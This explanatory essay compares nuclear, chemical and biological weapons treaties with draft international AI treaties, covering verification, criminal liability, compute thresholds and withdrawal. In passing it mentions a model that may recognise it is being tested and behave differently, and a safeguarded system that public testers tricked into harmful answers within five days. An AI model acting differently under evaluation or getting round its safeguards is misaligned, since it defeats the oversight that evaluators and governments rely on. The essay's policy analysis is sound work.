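Treaties against nuclear testing are easier to check because an explosion is hard to hide. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how many inspections they would need to tell small explosions from earthquakes. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it is still not in force because several states that must ratify it have not done so. Its monitoring network works nevertheless. The stations detect shock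 waves in the ground, the sea and the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. The network detected North Korea's test in 2006, even though the explosion was small.

A training run has no comparable signature. Satellite images can show a large data centre and its cooling equipment, but not whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Releasing a model is closer to a test explosion, because anyone can see it happen and examine the result. A ban on release alone would therefore be fairly easy to check, but it would allow a company to build a dangerous system and use it in secret.

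### Where AI resembles uranium enrichment and where it doesn't

Scher and colleagues believe that inspectors could verify compliance with an AI agreement because the chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development needs thousands of them. Uranium enrichment is a reasonable comparison, because the centrifuges that make fuel for power stations can also make uranium for bombs, just as the same chips can run an existing model or train a new one. Chips are harder to make than centrifuges. Pakistan built its enrichment plant using designs stolen from the Netherlands and parts bought abroad, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips.

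The machines' products are very different, though. An inventory check can reveal that 25 kg of uranium has been stolen, but not that a file of model weights has been copied, because the original is still there. The thief can then make as many more copies as he likes. Controls on chips can limit who trains a model and who runs it at scale, but they can't recover leaked weights.

The two technologies also differ in how much a ban would affect industry. The NPT could ban the weapon and leave most of the nuclear industry alone because power stations don't need weapons-grade uranium (about 90 per cent uranium-235). The fuel at Bushehr is 4.5 per cent uranium-235. AI has no such gap between the profitable product and the forbidden one. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, two models that anyone could download in 2025, took about four and five times as much training compute, respectively, as the MIRI draft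 would allow. The draft would let people keep using existing models but would stop companies from training new ones with that much compute.

Many of the chips belong to private owners, and the draft would forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which many companies and universities can afford. Unless owners moved their chips into fewer places, inspectors could have far more sites to visit than the roughly 1,300 that the IAEA visited in 2024. Companies would also worry about their secrets, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information.

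The NPT offers little guidance on inspecting the most powerful states. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, from Nuclear Engineering International, explains that the five nuclear-weapon states open only selected facilities to the IAEA and can withdraw material from safeguards. Under an AI treaty, inspections would have to be most thorough in the United States and China, where the leading developers are. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a better precedent. Under it, American inspectors spent 13 years checking what left a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. However, they were looking for missiles several metres long, which are easier to detect than AI development.

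Researchers who favour verification and those who are sceptical of it agree on more than they seem to. Scher and Thiergart think that countries could verify many kinds of AI agreement even at short notice, given enough political will and access to data centres. But they warn that most of the methods need years of development, and that a state could hide a large training run by spreading it over many small sites. Amodei, who considers a worldwide stop infeasible, could accept all of this and still doubt that countries would ever have the political will.

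The book's website answers that doubt much as Browne does, by arguing that no government that understood the danger would want to cheat. It adds that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons. But North Korea benefits from having those weapons without using them. If the website is right that superintelligence would kill everyone, an AI treaty would have to stop countries from building it at all, and the NPT failed to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

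## How weapons treaties make individuals criminally liable

Treaties on biological weapons, chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions apply to individuals, but only through national law. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds governments and has no clause on punishing individuals.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which took effect in 1997, has the most developed system. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some pen inks, but one chemical step turns it into mustard gas. A factory that makes or uses more than a tonne of it a year has to tell its government. The government passes the figures to the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which can inspect factories that handle more than 10 tonnes. The treaty also requires each member country to have a law under which it can prosecute a citizen, such as an engineer at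 the factory, who makes mustard gas.

### What the clauses require

Article IV of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), as quoted in UNODA's *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention*, requires each member to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development, production and possession of biological weapons on its territory or under its control. The article doesn't mention criminal law, and governments have read it differently. Britain created a specific offence in 1974, before it ratified the convention. The United States ratified it in 1975 but had no specific offence until 1990.

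Article VII of the CWC (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article VII National Implementation Measures*) is stricter. Each member must ban people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention bans states from doing. It must also enact "penal legislation" to that effect, which must cover its own citizens anywhere in the world. OPCW guidance accepts administrative sanctions, such as a regulator's fines, as "penal" along with criminal ones, so a drafter who wants prison sentences should specify criminal offences.

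| | Duty to punish | Citizens abroad | International inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons (1972) | Implied | Not mentioned | None |
| Chemical weapons (1993) | "Penal legislation" | Covered | Permanent staff |
| Landmines (1997) | "Penal sanctions" | Covered if under the state's jurisdiction | None, though members can send a fact-finding mission |
| Cluster munitions (2008) | "Penal sanctions" | Covered if under the state's jurisdiction | None |

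These duties last only as long as a state stays in the treaty. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. By early 2026, Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had also left the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. The treaty no longer requires them to outlaw making landmines.

MIRI's draft AI treaty is closer to the Biological Weapons Convention than to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Article I would have each member "prohibit and prevent" the development of ASI within its borders and jurisdiction. *Article IX*, on the same site, would add penalties for forbidden research and any statutes needed to impose them. Neither article expressly covers citizens who do the work abroad. If an American researcher moved to a country outside the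 treaty, the United States would have no clear duty to make her work there a crime. Copying the CWC's wording on citizens abroad would create that duty.

### How many states have passed the laws

By July 2025, 166 of the CWC's 193 members had reported implementing laws, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Of those, only 130 had laws that covered everything the OPCW considers the minimum, including controls on trade in chemicals, penalties, and jurisdiction over citizens abroad. The 27 members not among the 166 had no law or hadn't reported one, and nine of them answered the latest request for information. All these figures rely on governments' own reports.

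In 2021, 118 members had complete laws (OPCW, 2021). That number has since grown by about three a year, and at that rate the remaining 63 members would have complete laws by about 2046. The BWC has no inspectorate to keep a similar count. Its members have agreed to submit yearly returns that cover their laws, among other things, but only about half do.

Japan, for example, signed the CWC in 1993 but had not yet made it a crime to produce the nerve agent sarin when the sect Aum Shinrikyo built a plant to make it. Late in 1994 the police found traces of sarin in soil near the sect's compound. In March 1995 its members released sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. Parliament banned producing sarin the following month. The police had other grounds for investigating the sect, so the missing law was not the only reason they failed to stop it.

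The UN Security Council can impose legal duties on states faster than a treaty can. In April 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member, including those that have joined none of the weapons treaties. Earlier that year the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had admitted selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The resolution, as quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, obliges states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against non-state actors who make, acquire or transfer nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financiers.

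The UN (2011) counted at least 140 states that had complied by adopting such laws, up from 65 in 2006. Some governments objected that the Security Council was writing laws for the rest of the world. South Africa announced in 2007 that it would not accept "externally imposed norms or standards" on matters for its own parliament, according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction. South Africa later voted to extend the mandate of the committee that oversees the resolution, and also chaired the committee.

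A UN Security Council resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 could oblige every state to outlaw private work on superintelligence, without waiting for each one to ratify a treaty. Either the United States or China could veto it. Resolution 1540 also defines a non-state actor as someone who acts without a state's lawful authority, so a resolution that used the same definition would not stop government laboratories from continuing.

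### One treaty with inspectors and one without

Comparing the biological and chemical weapons conventions is close to an experiment on the value of inspections. Both forbid states to develop, make or keep a whole class of weapons, and nearly every state belongs to both, but only the chemical convention has inspectors.

The Soviet Union joined the BWC in 1975 and violated it until the Soviet state collapsed. Its secret organisation Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, officially to make vaccines and other medical products. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak, but no country complained to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Such a complaint was the convention's only formal remedy.

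The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson at first found the meat story plausible. He could not lead a team to the city until 1992. The pattern of deaths there showed that the wind had carried the spores from the laboratory. By then Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, had defected to Britain and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin soon admitted that it had existed.

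The CWC has a much better record on weapons that states declare. According to the OPCW (2023), inspectors verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes, and the last declared munition was destroyed at a plant in Kentucky in July 2023.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a worse record on hidden weapons. Syria joined in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack in Ghouta killed about 1,400 people, and declared a stockpile that inspectors helped to remove. From 2014, the OPCW could not confirm that the declaration was complete. Government forces used sarin again in 2017, at Khan Shaykhun, and a chlorine attack followed in Douma in 2018. The other members took away Syria's voting rights in 2021.

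After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government helped inspectors, who in May 2026 found undeclared weapons, including rockets of the type used in Ghouta (Flatoff, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). Syria has since detained 18 suspects, including former technical officials (Statement, *OPCW finds undeclared chemical weapons in Syria*). The OPCW restored the country's voting rights in July. In August it verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

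The convention lets any member that suspects hidden weapons demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. As of the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no state had ever requested one. A state that requests one may reveal what its spies know, will look foolish if inspectors find nothing, and can expect a similar demand in return. Members have instead agreed on missions case by case, in Syria, Britain, Ukraine and elsewhere.

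Governments have also neglected the practical preparations for challenge inspections. In May 2025, 51 members had not told the OPCW where its inspectors could enter their country, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies the inspectors could use. The annotated MIRI draft would make challenge inspections harder to start, because a majority of its council would have to approve each one. It would be better to copy the CWC's rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects.

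The comparison has obvious flaws as an experiment. A biological weapons programme needs less space and equipment than a chemical one, so inspectors might have missed part of Biopreparat too. The CWC also took effect after the Cold War, when Russia and the United States already wanted to get rid of old stockpiles that were expensive to guard. Still, inspectors with access to Sverdlovsk in 1979 could have tested the meat story within weeks, and the OPCW's doubts about Syria's declaration proved correct.

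### An implementing law that reached too far

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered her friend's baby. Over several months in 2006 and 2007, she spread two toxic chemicals, one from her employer and one from Amazon, on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend noticed the powder nearly every time and suffered only a minor burn on her thumb.

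Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the CWC. That law defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, and forbids using one except for peaceful purposes and a few other permitted ones. Bond received six years in prison. In Bond v. United States (2014), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant a law on chemical warfare to cover a local assault. Three of the nine justices thought the text plainly covered her conduct and would have struck down that part of the law. The majority did not decide how far Congress can use a treaty to legislate on matters that the Constitution leaves to the states.

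The constitutional question matters less for AI, since training a large model for sale is interstate commerce, which Congress can regulate without a treaty. Copying a treaty's definitions would still be a problem. The annotated MIRI draft says that its definition of AI may be too broad and should not cover spellcheckers. Under another clause, unauthorised development that breaks the treaty's limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This rule spares governments a pointless argument about motives, but in an American criminal trial it would probably be unconstitutional, like the presumption of intent in Sandstrom v. Montana. Congress could instead punish training above the limit without permission, and make the developer's aim relevant only to the sentence.

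### Reaching people abroad

Suppose a French scientist runs a forbidden AI project in a country that won't prosecute her, and later takes a holiday in London. An AI treaty like the CWC would require France, but not Britain, to have a law that covered her. British police could arrest her only if France asked for her extradition and the two countries' rules allowed it.

Treaties on hijacking, hostage-taking and torture close this gap with a duty to extradite or prosecute. A member state that finds a suspect on its territory must hand the person over or submit the case to its own prosecutors, wherever the crime took place. Chad's former dictator Hissène Habré lived in Senegal for years after he lost power in 1990. Belgium wanted to try him for torture, and in 2012 the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, ruled that Senegal had broken the Torture Convention by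 neither extraditing him nor submitting his case to its prosecutors. A special court in Senegal sentenced Habré to life imprisonment in 2016.

The duty would suit a treaty between the United States and China, which have no extradition treaty. Chinese law also forbids extraditing Chinese citizens, so China would have to prosecute Chinese suspects itself. If it held a sham trial, the United States could complain that China had broken a specific promise.

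Universal jurisdiction is a state's power to try certain crimes even if it has no connection with the place, the suspect or the victims. For a few crimes, such as piracy, genocide and war crimes, states accept this power without a treaty. In January 2022 a German court sentenced Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence officer, to life imprisonment for crimes against humanity in a Damascus prison. Serving leaders are much harder to prosecute. In July 2025 France's highest court annulled a warrant for Bashar al-Assad over the Ghouta chemical attack because he was still president of Syria, and therefore immune, when judges issued it. Judges issued another after he had lost that immunity. States have not generally accepted universal jurisdiction over AI development, so a state that claimed it over superintelligence research would probably need a treaty.

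The most complete model for such a treaty comes from the Harvard Sussex Program, an academic group on chemical and biological weapons that Meselson ran with the British researcher Julian Robinson. *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* (Meselson and Robinson, 2003) explains that the group's draft, begun in 1996, would make it an international crime for anyone to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or use these weapons, or to give substantial help. Members would have to extradite or prosecute any suspect on their territory. Suspects could argue in their defence that they reasonably believed their conduct was lawful, but not that they were following a superior's orders or acting in an official capacity.

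The draft was meant to make people liable before anyone used a weapon, which existing international criminal law does badly. In the 1980s the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Iraq more than 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol. A Dutch court convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes, because Iraq had made mustard gas from the chemical and used it on Iranians and Kurds. If Iraq had only stockpiled the gas, that charge would have failed. A superintelligence offence also has to apply before any harm is done.

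The Netherlands presented the Harvard Sussex draft to other EU governments in January 2002, and the British government listed it among its options that April, but it has never become a treaty. This is discouraging for an AI treaty, because almost every government already condemned the weapons the draft covers. However, Meselson and Robinson were asking governments to add a third treaty to two existing ones, whereas the negotiators of a new AI treaty could include the duty to extradite or prosecute from the beginning. They would need to define the crime differently, because the Harvard Sussex draft, like Britain's 1974 act, exempts peaceful purposes.

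### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Governments agreed on its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, in 1998, and it took effect in 2002. The court normally has jurisdiction over crimes committed by a member country's citizens or on its territory. It takes a case only if national courts are unwilling or unable to deal with it properly.

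Members of the International Criminal Court can add crimes to its statute, as they did with aggression, which means planning or waging an illegal war. The 1998 statute named the crime but did not define it. The members agreed on a definition in Kampala in 2010, and the court could not apply it until July 2018. Only people who effectively control or direct a state's political or military action can commit aggression. The court has no jurisdiction over aggression by citizens of non-members unless the UN Security Council refers the case, and it has not yet tried anyone for this crime.

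Campaigners want to add ecocide, the severe destruction of nature, to the crimes the International Criminal Court can prosecute. In 2021, a panel of lawyers proposed a definition that covers unlawful or wanton acts by people who know their acts are substantially likely to cause severe and either widespread or long-lasting damage to the environment. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed the crime to the court's members in 2024, but the members haven't adopted it. The definition is a useful model for AI because it would make people criminally liable for knowingly creating a danger, whether or not the damage occurs.

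### Superintelligence as a crime against humanity

In a note to Article IX of its draft, MIRI suggests that governments explore extending the definition of crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately seeks to develop ASI "at the expense of the people of Earth". The argument for this is that an act that threatens everyone should be treated as a crime against humanity as a whole. Meselson and Robinson make a similar case for their own draft, arguing that purely national laws can't convey universal condemnation.

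A training run that has harmed nobody does not fit the present definition of crimes against humanity, which covers acts such as murder, enslavement and torture, committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that furthers the policy of a state or organisation. The Rome Statute forbids judges to extend a crime's definition by analogy. Unless that definition provides otherwise, the accused must also have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. A chief executive who believes there is a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence will kill everyone, and builds it in the hope of curing cancer, meets neither condition.

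MIRI's wording doesn't solve this problem, because hardly any researchers would see their work as being at humanity's expense. The wording might cover someone who wants AI to replace people, but not the companies MIRI worries about most. A separate crime modelled on ecocide, of developing ASI while knowing there is a substantial risk of catastrophe, would fit those companies better.

An amendment would need the support of two-thirds of the court's members if they couldn't reach consensus. Even then, it would apply only to the states that ratified it. The court could not try the citizens of a member that refused, or anyone for acts on that member's territory. When the members added new war crimes in 2010, they agreed to give non-members the same protection. Under that rule, the court could not try an American who developed ASI in Germany, even if Germany had accepted the amendment.

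The United States and China are not members of the court. China voted against the Rome Statute in 1998. The United States signed it in 2000, announced in 2002 that it would not join, and imposed sanctions on the court's judges and officials in 2025. The Security Council can refer cases from non-members, but both countries could veto a referral. The court also has no police. In September 2024 Mongolia, a member, hosted President Vladimir Putin despite the court's warrant for his arrest.

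The court's members include countries important to AI, such as Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and the Netherlands, home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. An amendment that both countries ratified could cover these companies' managers, but national laws could reach them sooner. For American and Chinese developers, a duty to extradite or prosecute in a treaty that both governments had joined would be more useful, because it would rely on courts that each government already accepts.

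## Writing the treaty

A duty to extradite or prosecute only helps if a treaty specifies what its members must forbid. Three drafts from 2023 to 2025 would forbid different things. The earliest sets a worldwide limit on training compute. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let companies exceed a limit if they satisfied auditors. MIRI's draft would stop work on more capable general-purpose AI until researchers knew how to make it safe, which its authors think could take decades.

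### A worldwide limit on compute

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty of fourteen articles with the researcher Akash Wasil. Members would have to regulate any system trained with more than 10²¹ operations (the "Danger Threshold") and forbid any system above 10²⁴ (the "Moratorium Threshold"). Sixteen H100 chips running at full speed would pass the lower limit in less than a day.

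A separate clause forbids AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of intellectual tasks, however little compute it took. No system fit that description in 2023, but the best models of late 2026 arguably do, so the clause would now ban products already on the market.

The Moratorium Threshold would do the same, because it covers possession and use as well as development. GPT-4, already on sale in 2023, was trained with more than ten times the permitted compute, and the draft makes no exception for existing models. A student with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on a hard disk would possess a forbidden system.

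The definition of an operation has the opposite fault. It counts only 32-bit operations, meaning arithmetic on numbers stored as 32 binary digits. Developers do most of their training with 16 or 8 digits because shorter numbers are faster to process, so a literal reading would exclude most training.

Members promise to negotiate in good faith to create the draft's main institution, an agency that would enforce the treaty, adjust the limits and do research on powerful AI. Until then, they would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, but the draft has no voting rule for changing them. Under the general law of treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so members could end up with different limits.

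The treaty would take effect 60 days after any two states had ratified it, so Iceland and Fiji could bring it into force without stopping any large training runs. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is too hard to bring into force, because 44 named states must ratify it. An AI treaty could reasonably require ratification by only the United States and China.

### Development under audit

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists the provisions of a Conditional AI Safety Treaty but does not give a full legal text. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in Britain, the United States, Japan and elsewhere, would set a compute threshold. They would examine each model above it at intervals during training, with access to its internal workings. If they found the risk unacceptable, the member state would have to make sure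 the developer paused. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management.

The institutes would also set the threshold for regulation. Earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed put it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

If the tests worked, this treaty would cost much less than a ban, because a company whose model passed could carry on. But the British institute has said that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. The provisions are also unclear about what happens when a test is inconclusive. One sentence requires the institutes to be convinced that the risk is acceptable, while the next requires a pause only if they determine that it is unacceptable. If a half-trained model behaves well but the testers can't tell whether it recognised the test, training must stop under the first sentence but can continue under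 the second.

Researchers disagree about which rule is better. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, while Luca Righetti wants tests that would show danger clearly enough to persuade policymakers to act. Inconclusive results will be common for years, so this choice would largely determine whether the treaty worked as a ban or as light regulation.

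It is also unclear what happens if the institutes disagree. Security rules may allow only the American institute to look inside American models and only Chinese officials to look inside Chinese ones. Each side would then have to trust tests run by a government that wants its own companies to win.

### The purpose and governing body of MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit models by what they can do, and they use compute only as a substitute. MIRI published one version of its draft in September 2025 and a substantially different one in November. It still presented the November version as its proposal in May 2026.

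Article I forbids members to develop or deploy ASI, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It also forbids work that makes material progress towards ASI, because a ban on the finished system alone might apply too late. Members must help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop non-members. Without that duty, a member could comply with the ban itself but still protect a project in a non-member state.

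The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons has been cited as a precedent for banning a dangerous technology early. It forbids states to use or transfer these weapons but still lets them build them. An ASI treaty that let states build ASI would defeat its purpose.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the November agreement by consensus. Because diplomats can't keep up with AI research on their own, a Coalition Technical Body would receive declarations, coordinate monitoring and propose changes to the limits. The council would sit above this body because neither government would let officials it couldn't overrule control its AI industry.

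The September version was much more like existing international organisations. Every member had one vote in its conference, and its council had 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. Most council decisions needed only a majority, so the elected members could outvote the permanent ones. Either version would need a new organisation. *Article III*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that the IAEA was more than a decade old when the NPT gave it inspection duties, and that AI has no such body.

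The November design is more likely to attract the two governments that matter most. But each would have a veto over everything the council does, including a challenge inspection of its own laboratories and a finding that it had broken the agreement. The council could exclude the accused state from the vote, but it would first need some neutral members, because with only two members the accuser would judge alone.

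### Limits on training

The November draft sets these limits:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, then written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ | Forbidden |

A South Korean hospital that wanted to train a model with 2 × 10²² operations would have to submit its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and wait for an American and a Chinese inspector to sign. The technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ operations, but either the American or the Chinese government could veto them.

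The upper limit is meant to prevent dangerous models. The lower limit lets officials see how capable models of a permitted size are becoming, which they need to know to adjust the upper limit. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, so a hobbyist is unlikely to reach that many by accident.

Critics can fairly object that developers have already exceeded 10²⁴ operations by a factor of several hundred without causing a catastrophe. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* cites uncertainty about which level is dangerous as a reason for caution. A limit meant to last for decades also has to account for better methods.

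The draft's counting rule avoids the mistake in the 2023 treaty. Officials would count the total number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever was higher, so a developer would gain nothing by switching to shorter numbers.

However, it has a different loophole, because the limits apply to a "training run" and the articles have no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could do 100 runs of 9 × 10²¹ operations, none of which would need approval, and reach 9 × 10²³ in under two years on sixteen H100s. Elsewhere in the paper, Scher and colleagues say the limit applies to total training compute, and the articles should use the same wording.

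### Chips and research

Within 120 days, members would have to list every cluster of AI chips above the 16-H100 limit and place it in a declared facility. They would update the list every 90 days and get approval before moving chips. Without a register, inspectors could check only the chips that honest owners showed them. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a shared building and use them remotely.

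The technical body would also monitor chip factories. Members could normally buy chips from each other, but sales of chip-making equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. Chips usually last only a few years, whereas a factory could keep supplying a state with new ones long after that state left the agreement. The council could cap annual chip production to prevent stockpiling.

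Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research on better AI chips, new ways to manufacture them, and methods of training AI across many scattered sites. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but consider them unavoidable. They assume that efficiency improves threefold a year, half the rate that Ho and colleagues estimate. Even at that rate, a training run of 10²² operations would, in a little over four years, produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today. Anyone with sixteen H100s could then train such a model in a week without permission, which the treaty was meant to prevent.

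The technical body could redraw the research categories as the field changed, so the Manchester lecturer's method for halving training compute might be lawful when she began the work and prohibited by the time she published it. An implementing law should therefore punish only research in categories that her own government had already published.

### Access to existing AI

People could keep using today's models under the MIRI draft, because nobody can recall weights that are already on thousands of computers. The limit on further training is meant to stop developers from turning an old model into a much stronger one. That limit, 10²³ operations, is about a quarter of 1 per cent of the compute Meta used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. It would prevent a major upgrade, but it would still allow far more training than anyone needs to remove a model's refusals.

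Inspectors would have to confirm that chips were running permitted work, and owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't check. A company could therefore lose its computing capacity without breaking any rules.

This part of the draft also relies on its authors' judgement in August 2025 that existing models couldn't do enough research to bring superintelligence much closer. That is hard to maintain after METR's November 2026 estimate that most of the speed-up in Anthropic's progress came from AI. Scher and colleagues accept that once AI can automate much of AI development, governments have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. A treaty signed now would probably need such controls from the start.

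### Revision and withdrawal

The United States and China could amend the MIRI agreement without the consent of any other member. A review conference every three years would be open to all, but it could not change the text. If France joined, for example, it would be agreeing in advance to any amendments the two countries later made. A fairer rule would still let either country veto an amendment, but would also require two-thirds of the other members to approve it.

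The agreement has no end date. A state could leave on the same ground as under the NPT, but with 12 months' notice instead of three. During that year it would have to destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or transfer them to a site approved by the council. This is meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit from the NPT.

The rule might work against a middle-sized country, but the United States and China seem very unlikely to obey it. Either could also veto the arrangements for its own disarmament, because the draft lets a council member keep its veto after giving notice. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which each country could permanently shut down the other's clusters.

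### The three drafts side by side

| | Compute cap (2023) | Conditional treaty (2025) | MIRI draft (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Human-level AI and all systems above 10²⁴ operations | Continuing with a model that auditors find too dangerous | ASI, training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards ASI |
| Who decides | A yearly conference, later an agency | AI safety institutes, with states enforcing pauses | The United States and China, by consensus |
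| Who may join | Any state | Not specified, but it needs the United States and China | The United States and China first, then others |
| What members gain | A promise to spread the benefits of safe AI worldwide | Nothing specific | Access to AI chips and chip-making equipment |
| How limits change | Yearly review, with no voting rule | The institutes revise them | The technical body proposes changes and either power can veto them |
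| How it ends | The agency may lift the cap once it can build such AI safely | No rule | No end date |
| Notice to leave | 6 months | No rule | 12 months |

The choice between the Conditional treaty and MIRI's depends mainly on whether tests can reveal danger in time. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues much more fully that the danger exists than that a treaty is needed or that it should be enacted now. Scher and colleagues supply part of the missing argument. They point out that if developers train a model that is dangerous merely to run, a treaty has to police everyone who might run it, which is much more intrusive than preventing the training. That is a good reason to stop early, but it doesn't show that the limit should be 10²⁴ operations.

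### What would persuade other countries to join

A lower risk of catastrophe benefits every country, whether or not it joins the treaty, so a government may prefer to let others bear the restrictions. The 2023 draft does nothing to counter this incentive, because it provides for distributing the benefits of safe AI globally, including to non-members.

MIRI's draft reserves AI chips for members. For a country like Kenya, which makes no advanced chips, this is more a threat than a reward, since joining would mainly preserve its ability to buy them. The NPT offered more, at least on paper, by committing members to share equipment and knowledge. An AI treaty could also offer more by guaranteeing members affordable access to permitted models.

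Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit-sharing the most promising incentives. They describe a plan by Robert Trager and others in which an international body would certify states that met its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Staying out would be expensive if the United States and China both took part.

### Changing a limit quickly

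A numerical limit written into a treaty is clear, but it goes out of date. A body that can change the limit needs enough independence to act quickly, and governments dislike giving officials that much power. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a limit at once if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

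Suppose researchers find a way to cut the compute needed for training tenfold, and the head of the technical body lowers the limit to 10²³ operations. A Chinese company halfway through a larger run has to stop. If China then withholds its approval, the company can resume on the thirty-first day. It would be safer to let an emergency reduction stand unless both governments voted to reverse it, while still requiring both to agree to any increase.

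The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, is a useful precedent. If its members can't reach consensus, they can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind even members that voted against them. Governments accepted this partly because industry had found substitutes for the chemicals, but AI companies have no comparable substitute for larger training runs.

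### Military and government projects

All three drafts are meant to cover governments as well as companies, unlike the American state laws that exempt some federal work. The 2023 draft expressly forbids military development, and Scholefield and colleagues would ideally include military models too.

MIRI's draft applies the same training limits to armed forces but allows lighter monitoring at sensitive sites, such as more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Few defence ministries would join without this. But a government that wanted to cheat would probably do it at one of these sites. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that unequal monitoring could look unfair. The treaty could reduce the temptation to cheat by limiting the number of sensitive sites each state may declare and the number of chips at each.

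### Deciding when to lift the restrictions

Scher and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions once AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest conditions such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems, the problems of making AI reliably pursue what people intend. The treaty's articles include none of these conditions, and a government may hesitate to sign a ban without knowing what would end it.

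*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines the exit rules of earlier weapons and environmental treaties. These rules mostly covered states that wanted to leave early, and none set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. For AI, Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for resuming development. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

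A good condition for lifting the ban is difficult to write. Members might, for instance, require a capable model that expert attackers can't trick into giving harmful answers. Finke describes a system that no tester defeated on all ten test cases in about 3,000 hours of such testing. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A condition based on an absence of AI accidents would be worse, because someone who wanted to keep the ban could cause accidents on purpose.

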